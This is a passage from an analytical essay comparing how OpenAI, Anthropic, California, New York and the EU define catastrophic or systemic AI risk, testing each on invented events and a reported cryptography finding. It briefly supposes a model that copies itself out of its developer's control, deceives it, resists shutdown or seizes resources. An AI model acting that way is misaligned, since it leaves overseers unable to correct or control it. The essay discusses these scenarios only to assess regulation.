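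The expansion has some benefits. Developers who consider more kinds of harm are more likely to notice how those harms interact. They also have to specify which dangers they have dealt with, since the word "safe" no longer makes that clear. Fearnley and Habli expect this to improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

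It also has drawbacks. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Other researchers object to the focus on extinction and don't want to be associated with the movements behind it. A very wide concept can also make it easier for a company to present general improvements in its models as progress on safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini raise a similar concern that companies could exploit the narrow concept.

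Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the expansion is good overall. They ask people to state which concept of safety they are using. This would reduce misunderstandings but would not settle who gets the funding.

### A research field and a legal duty

Defenders of a catastrophe test argue mainly that it directs scarce attention to the worst dangers and that it keeps duties narrow enough to enforce. OpenAI uses the first argument to defend its high bar. If ten testers have six weeks before a release, they can spend 15 weeks of work on each of four dangers, but only a week and a half on each of forty. The argument is weaker if a company can afford more testers, as the largest developers probably can.

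The technology journalist Reed Albergotti, whom Fearnley and Habli quote, offers a comparison for the second argument. The US agency responsible for workplace safety protects workers from physical harm, and he asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination. A different agency enforces the laws against discrimination at work. A narrow safety law can therefore be reasonable even if it leaves out serious harms, provided another law covers them.

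The wide definition would make a very poor trigger for a strict duty. It sorts research projects by their aims, while a duty has to apply to models, companies or events. The nearest equivalent rule would require developers to halt work on any model that could cause harm. Every model could cause some harm, if only through the electricity used to train it, so developers would have to stop all their work or regulators would have to ignore the rule.

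A needless halt could also lose a developer months of work, whereas a conference that accepts an irrelevant paper loses half an hour. And a model has either crossed a threshold or not, while a research community can give each project more or less attention.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not propose such a rule, so these problems do not undermine their view of the field, but the problems are a reason to use more than one concept. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that a concept should be split in two only if the parts serve different functions and reflect a real difference in the world. This would rule out, for example, dividing justice according to the first letter of each decision procedure's name. Separate concepts for choosing what to study and for deciding when to halt a model pass this test. A researcher could consistently use the wide definition for the field, a narrower one for incident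 reports and a catastrophe test for halting development.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument does apply to one part of company policies, the choice of which capabilities to track. At this stage, OpenAI's definition of severe harm can exclude a danger before anyone has studied it closely. A wider definition would add little work here. Staff could look briefly at more kinds of harm, with help from experts on manipulation or discrimination, and apply the strict duties only to the harms that turned out to be large enough.

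### Harm that builds up without a single event

A catastrophe test may also miss some catastrophes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse. A decisive risk comes from one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

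Some definitions of catastrophe exclude the accumulative kind. The philosopher Toby Ord, as Kasirzadeh quotes him, understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that another model of existential risk considers too few ways a threat could arise.

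Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Society might have recovered from the blackouts without the earlier damage, but instead markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into wars.

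California's definition requires a single incident, so it could cover the attack on the power grids but not the years of damage that made it so destructive. The developer of the attacking model would have had to plan for such a risk, but companies whose models had only weakened trust would not. Kasirzadeh also thinks a modest shock could cause a collapse once society is fragile. In that case, even the final event might look too small to meet the definition until the collapse was under way.

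Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. People notice what is happening to them, organize and change course, so harm can slow or reverse as well as build up. Jedlička's claim that Kasirzadeh's feedback loops only make matters worse is a little unfair, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and says that society's ability to correct itself shrinks over time. But her scenario gives little idea of how strong the resistance would be. Because resistance could change how harm develops, a regulator couldn't simply project this year's damage forward and would have to keep measuring it.

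Accumulative harm can also fall far short of collapse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a test that examines one reply at a time would not detect a problem. But over many sessions, the chatbot may make other explanations harder for the user to consider.

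The evidence that this happens is still limited. Li and colleagues cite a four-week randomized study in which the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the study can't show that the extra use was the cause. In another study, three weeks with a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their social interactions.

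### What a definition would need to count it

Li and colleagues argue that identifying this kind of harm requires specifying the bad outcome and choosing a baseline and a period. A legal definition would also need a rule for adding up the harm and a level at which duties begin.

Suppose that criminals use chatbots from three companies to commit 1.5 million small frauds a year, each costing the victim $2,000. The total is $3 billion, but no single fraud comes anywhere near California's figure of $1 billion. To count these frauds together, a definition would need:

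- an outcome that people can measure, such as the money victims lose
- a baseline: if similar frauds cost $1.8 billion a year before chatbots, and nothing else has changed, AI has added $1.2 billion
- a period: the added loss passes $1 billion over a year, but is only $100 million in an average month
- a rule for combining companies: if their chatbots account for 50, 30 and 20 percent of the added loss, their shares are $600 million, $360 million and $240 million, and none reaches $1 billion alone
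- a level low enough to leave time to act

A law could deal with the fourth problem by setting the threshold for the whole industry and imposing duties on every company responsible for more than a small share of the harm. Those shares would still be hard to work out, since most victims won't know which chatbot the criminals used.

Fraud is easy to measure because its victims lose money, but there is no agreed unit for trust in elections or for a person's ability to think independently. Kasirzadeh doesn't set a critical level for such harms. When critics object that nobody could track so many small effects, she replies that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. That is a good reason to fund research, but a company needs to know which findings would require it to act. The EU's definition of systemic risk can include gradual harm, but it doesn't specify a baseline, a period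 or a level either.

The usual duties also fit accumulative harm badly. A deadline for reporting an incident doesn't apply if there is no incident. Halting one model may achieve little when the harm comes from many models and from how people use them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control would have to come later, through how society adopts AI and provides for people who lose their jobs. A developer can do only a small part of this work.

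A duty to conduct regular studies would be more suitable. Li and colleagues want companies that offer AI companions or personal advisers to disclose which patterns of use they have tested, on whom and for how long, and to give independent researchers appropriate access. They also warn that looking for harmful patterns can require reading intimate conversation histories, so a careless safety rule could create a new privacy problem.

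### Judging a threshold that someone has simply set

All these proposals assume that philosophers can tell a good threshold from a bad one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) is more cautious. It sets out a procedure for judging definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI with broadly human-level abilities. The procedure rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, including whether independent people could test for it and whether its meaning stays stable over time. The paper does not rate company safety levels, because companies set these "by fiat" to control decisions, whereas the definitions it rates are meant to describe or measure something.

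The distinction is sound but limited. A stipulated threshold can't misrepresent an existing idea in the way a definition of AGI can misrepresent the idea of general intelligence that people were already arguing about. But it can still serve its purpose badly, and some of the paper's criteria can help show when it does.

A definition rates only "partial" on testability if it leaves open a boundary that could change the result. California's definition would probably get that rating because the statute doesn't define "serious injury". OpenAI's Critical level probably would too, because the words "many" and "hardened" leave its boundary open. A definition rates high on stability only if revisions apply just to future cases and earlier results remain interpretable. Anthropic's threshold for automated research might fall short because the company reworded it between its April and August findings.

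These ratings don't carry over directly to safety thresholds, which serve a different purpose. Aguilera Briones distinguishes adjudication (settling whether a system is AGI) from "risk-gating" (triggering protective action early). Some false alarms are reasonable in risk-gating, and OpenAI accepted the possibility of one when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution. A vague threshold may therefore work tolerably well if the company resolves doubts in favor of caution, though it would be a poor way to settle whether AGI had arrived.

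Conceptual engineering is least helpful for choosing exact numbers. It can show that one death is too low a threshold for halting a whole industry, and that a million is too high for a duty to report accidents. It offers little guidance on whether California should have chosen 50 people or 100, because either number would serve the law's purpose. It also can't settle a dispute about the purpose itself. If a regulator wants early warnings and a company wants predictable release dates, a philosopher can say which wording suits each of them but can't say whose aim should prevail.

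It matters who has the authority to make these choices. In a separate audit of company thresholds, Aguilera Briones asks who wrote the definition, who gains from the result, who decides whether a system meets the definition, who can check or appeal that decision, and who can change the rule. According to the audit, OpenAI and Anthropic both write their own thresholds and decide when a model meets them. Anthropic does somewhat better because it publishes numbered revisions with justifications and says it hopes to have independent outside review.

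The audit also covers a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which some of Microsoft's rights lasted until OpenAI achieved AGI. According to public reports, OpenAI alone would originally have decided when that had happened. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 they changed the terms again so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technical milestones. Microsoft had a say in both changes because it was a party to the contract, but the public has no say when a company rewrites its own safety threshold.

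## The same events under each definition

The simplest way to compare the definitions of OpenAI, Anthropic, California and the European Union is to apply them to the same events. The first four events below are invented, and the fifth is real:

1. The business attack (invented): criminals use a model's help to attack several large companies and direct every step themselves. The companies lose $3 billion in business while their systems are down, but the attack destroys no property.
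2. The chemical release (invented): a terrorist makes a toxic chemical with a model's help and releases it. It seriously injures 60 people and kills nobody.
3. The 200 poisonings (invented): over a year, 200 unconnected people each make a chemical weapon with expert-level help from the same model. Each kills five people, for a total of 1,000.
4. The escaped copy (invented): a model copies itself to a server outside its developer's control and does nothing further.
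5. The cryptography finding (real): in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

For the first three events, the table shows whether each definition covers harm of that kind and size. The last two have not hurt anyone, so the table shows whether each definition covers the risk they reveal. The company columns use OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The European column assumes the model did something weaker models could not, because "systemic risk" includes only risks specific to the most advanced models.

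| Event | OpenAI: severe harm | Anthropic: catastrophic risk | California: catastrophic risk | EU: systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business attack | No: far below hundreds of billions of dollars | No: it destabilizes no global system | No: people directed it, and lost business is probably not property | Probably: help with hacking is a listed risk |
| Chemical release | No: far below thousands of people | Probably not: small beside the harms it names | Yes, if the help was expert-level and not publicly available | Probably: chemical weapons are a listed risk |
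| 200 poisonings | Doubtful: "thousands" has no stated starting point | Doubtful: it gives no figure | No: no single incident harms more than 50 people | Probably: no single incident is necessary |
| Escaped copy | No: no harm, and no threshold for self-copying | Doubtful: depends on whether a later catastrophe becomes more likely | Doubtful: depends on what the copy could do next | Probably: loss of control is a listed risk |
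| Cryptography finding | Doubtful: a weakness is not yet a working attack | Doubtful: the harm fits, but no capability threshold does | Doubtful: depends on whether a model could use it unsupervised | Doubtful: the law may exempt unreleased models |

New York's column would be the same as California's. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* describes the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical.

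### A $3 billion attack that destroys nothing

Losses on this scale have already happened. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the financial impact of cyberattacks, estimated that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. Most of this came from lost production at the company and its suppliers.

California's definition excludes the business attack because people directed it and because lost sales are probably not property. It would still exclude the attack if the state lowered its $1 billion figure to $1 million.

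OpenAI does count economic damage, but it would take about 67 attacks of this size to reach $200 billion. The Preparedness Framework doesn't require the damage to come from one event, and it lists a greater "volume of existing cyberattacks" among the dangers of High hacking ability. A model that made such attacks routine could therefore need safeguards even though no single attack would count as severe harm.

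OpenAI's other document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is harder to apply because its phrase "$1 billion of property damages or losses" can be read two ways. If "property" describes only "damages", lost business counts. But OpenAI based the phrase on a California law that refers to "loss of" property, so it more likely covers only property losses.

### Sixty injuries and a thousand deaths

The 200 poisonings cause the most deaths of any event here, and most people would consider them far worse than the chemical release, but only the release meets California's definition, because the definition requires a single incident. That condition keeps a long series of ordinary crimes from counting as a catastrophe and gives officials a definite event to investigate.

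The result is less strange for planning than for reporting. California's definition covers what could happen, and after a few poisonings the developer could hardly deny that the next one might happen in a crowded station and kill more than 50 people, so it would have to address that risk in its published framework. But it would not have to report any of the 200 poisonings as a critical safety incident, and it would have to report the chemical release within 15 days.

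In Europe, a single death counts as a serious incident, so the developer might have to file 200 reports. The AI Office would get a warning after the first poisoning, before the other 199 happened.

Whether the poisonings meet OpenAI's definition depends on how many people count as "thousands". If each poisoner had also gravely injured five people, the total would be 2,000 and there would be little doubt. Anthropic's policy sets no minimum number. Its threshold for known chemical weapons is whether a model could help people with basic training make weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The poisonings would be good evidence that the model could, whether or not Anthropic called the deaths catastrophic.

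The cause of the deaths also matters. California's definition would exclude 1,000 deaths from a chatbot's bad medical advice, even if they all happened on one day, because bad advice is not one of the three routes to harm it covers.

### A model that escapes and does nothing

The escaped copy is sitting idle on a server and has done no damage, so it counts only under a definition that covers danger before harm occurs. OpenAI lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" only as a Research Category, defined as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The idle copy has shown only part of that ability. Even if a model showed all of it, the framework's "potential response" is to make the ability a Tracked Category, so OpenAI would first have to add a threshold for the model to cross.

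Anthropic might count the escape under its threshold for misaligned AI, which covers sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. The threshold would hardly apply if the company could find and delete the copy within an hour, but the case for applying it would be much stronger if the copy could hide indefinitely.

Under California's definition, the model has clearly evaded its developer's control, but someone must also show a material risk that it will harm more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The developer would probably have nothing to report unless the model had escaped by deceiving it. Gluck's summary lists property loss among the results that make a loss of control reportable, but the statute requires death or bodily injury.

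The European definition best fits a model that copies itself out of the company's systems, because every signatory to the Code of Practice must assess loss of control. The copying arguably also counts as theft of the model's weights, so the company might have to report a cybersecurity breach within five days.

### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and the companies are withholding their methods. The companies told the US government first and said the public faced no immediate threat.

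Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery new and valid, and said it concerned algorithms "currently in use" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agency warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later. An attacker could therefore use messages people send today to harm them several years from now.

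None of the four definitions clearly covers the ability to make such a discovery. OpenAI's hacking thresholds concern attacks and usable flaws. A mathematical weakness that nobody can yet exploit may not be "operationally relevant", as one test for High requires. If it could be exploited, it might open many well-protected systems at once, which would be much closer to Critical.

The ability would also be hard to judge under OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. The harm could be severe and irremediable, since nobody can make a secret private again after an enemy has read it. But OpenAI also requires that a danger be measurable, and testers can't easily design a test for a discovery that nobody has made. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework helps little, because it mainly covers released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around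 oversight.

Anthropic's idea of catastrophe fits this danger better than it fits any of the invented events. Broken encryption across banking, government and communications could well destabilize global systems. Yet the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, and for now Anthropic applies its threshold for automated research only to AI research. A model could therefore transform codebreaking without crossing any threshold in the policy.

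Under California's law, the risk would count as catastrophic if a model might exploit the weakness unsupervised, but probably not if criminals directed the attack. The discovery injured nobody and was not a critical safety incident. The finding might appear in the summaries the developers must send the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but only if they judged that it met the definition. The EU's Code lists hacking assistance as a systemic risk, but the Act exempts research on models not yet on the market.

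The companies still restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In the statement, neither company tied these steps to a threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* puts the new restriction in the rules for customers. The companies handled the discovery responsibly, but a company that kept such a finding to itself might not have broken any of these rules.

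A capability threshold could have been ready in time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. A developer could have responded by promising to tell the government and restrict the model as soon as one of its models found a weakness in cryptography that people rely on.

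### Three Mile Island was not "extraordinary"

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania suffered heavy damage and released radioactive material. The whole country followed the accident. Some people left the area, and the governor advised some of those within five miles to leave. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then had to apply a numerical threshold to decide whether the accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a term in a federal law on compensation.

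The law set two conditions, and an accident had to meet both:

1. It released a substantial amount of radioactive material, or caused substantial radiation, outside the site.
2. It had caused, or probably would cause, substantial damages to people or property outside the site.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination* (1980) found that the accident did not meet the first condition. The agency's staff estimated that even a hypothetical person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was strongest would generally have received about a tenth of the required dose. The highest dose any real person received was probably about 75 millirem, while the criterion was in the tens of thousands of millirem.

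Lawyers for people suing over the accident argued that a child who stayed at the site boundary and always moved downwind could have received a large enough thyroid dose. The commission rejected this scenario because it required the child to keep moving for the full 43 days of iodine releases. It would treat the numbers as a guide and allow for measurement errors, but only for realistic estimates.

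The commission made no finding on the second condition. People had claimed for mental suffering, lower property values and lost business, which were hard to calculate. The commission also doubted that Congress had meant to count losses that a substantial release of radiation had not caused. It noted that an even worse accident could force a widespread evacuation while releasing little radiation. Such an accident would fail the test, much as the business attack fails California's, because the damage would be large but of a kind the test does not count.

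A positive finding would have made it easier to win damages. Claimants would not have had to prove that the plant's operator was negligent, the defendants could not have blamed the claimants for their own injuries, and the deadline for suing would have been later. Claimants would still have had to prove their injury, its cost and its cause. After the negative finding, they could still sue, but under ordinary state and federal law.

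The commission agreed that the accident was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance", but it was applying a stipulated definition. It said the accident showed a need to re-examine the criteria, which dated from 1968. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Rulemaking Issue* records a later staff request to withdraw proposed amendments and deny a petition on the subject from two advocacy groups. According to Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000), the commission rejected that petition 21 years after receiving it.

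### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Instruments near the plant had recorded radiation levels, so the commission could show that the dose was too low even under assumptions that favored the claimants. An AI developer can seldom settle a doubtful case so firmly, because there is no instrument to measure how much a model contributed to an attack or whether a target was "hardened".

The finding also came after the accident and affected only compensation. Reactors needed licenses and had to follow detailed safety rules, so nobody relied on the definition of an extraordinary occurrence to prevent a meltdown. AI developers use their thresholds to decide on safeguards before anyone is hurt, so an error in a threshold could contribute to a disaster. The Illinois bill on AI developers' liability is a closer match, but it would have the opposite effect, because some victims would lose their claims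 if the disaster were large enough.

A public body made the nuclear decision. It held a hearing near the plant, received 58 general comments and published its reasoning, although Congress had barred courts from reviewing the result. Under a company policy, the developer usually decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination of extraordinary nuclear occurrence* (1968), once the commission had announced that it was considering an event, the event counted as not extraordinary if the commission made no finding within 90 days and did not extend the deadline. AI policies could easily repeat this weakness. Precautions should stay in place when a decision about a safety threshold is delayed.

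### The choices behind the results

The definitions differ in six main ways:

| Choice | OpenAI | Anthropic | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions in economic damage | No figure; existential threats and global destabilization as examples | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property, in one incident | No figure; significant impact, including on health, security, rights and society |
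| Causation | A plausible path that frontier AI makes possible | Varies by threshold, such as significant help to novices | Material contribution through one of three routes | Specific to the most advanced capabilities; for incidents, direct or indirect |
| Baseline | Tools of 2021 for biology and chemistry | AI models of 2023, as an example, for novel weapons | Information now public from sources other than AI models | None for the amount of harm |
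| Who decides | Company leaders, whom the board can reverse | Company officers, with the board or trust in some cases | The developer first, then the Attorney General and courts | The developer first, then the AI Office |
| Who may amend | The company | The company | The legislature | EU lawmakers; each company for its own risk tiers |
| What follows | Safeguards, or a halt at Critical | Reports and planned safeguards; delay in limited cases | Published plans and reports | Assessment, safeguards and reports; no release while the company judges the risk unacceptable |

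The size of the harm matters less than the public debate about numbers might suggest. California could cut its thresholds to 10 people and $200 million without changing any entry in the first table, but dropping the single-incident condition would make its definition cover the 200 poisonings. To cover the business attack, legislators would have to both count lost income and include attacks that people direct.

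If OpenAI lowered its thresholds to 50 people and $1 billion but still counted all economic damage, its definition would cover the business attack, the chemical release and the 200 poisonings. The company's duties would change much less, because it already tracks the hacking and weapons abilities behind those events. Lower thresholds would matter more for dangers it does not track, such as persuasion.

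Developers' duties depend most on what each policy requires once its definition applies. Suppose a developer concludes that its model poses a serious risk of helping someone kill 60,000 people. Every definition in the table would probably cover that risk. Under California's law, the developer must publish a summary of its assessment and may then release the model. Under the European Code, it must hold the model back until it judges the risk acceptable. If the model were OpenAI's and had reached the company's Critical level, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. New York's lawmakers lightened developers' duties by removing the ban on release.

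The next most important choice is who controls the definition. OpenAI's duty to halt is the strictest of these consequences, but OpenAI interprets the threshold and can rewrite it, so the duty protects the public only as far as the company is willing to apply it against itself. California's law imposes much lighter duties, but developers can't change its definition.

### One set of terms for the company, another for the law

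Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps its own definition separate from the legal ones. It publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework covers hacking as well as weapons, sabotage and loss of control.

In a June proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommended that lawmakers define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, though its own policy keeps the "plain meaning". These positions are consistent if a law needs a figure that courts can apply and a company wants room for judgment. The proposal would also widen the law's scope to cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded startup with few sales, which counts as small under SB 53.

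The separation affects which promises the state can enforce. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, in which the company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical appears only in the Preparedness Framework, so the state probably couldn't penalize a breach of it in the same way. The state might still have a case if OpenAI misled the public about what it had done, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.
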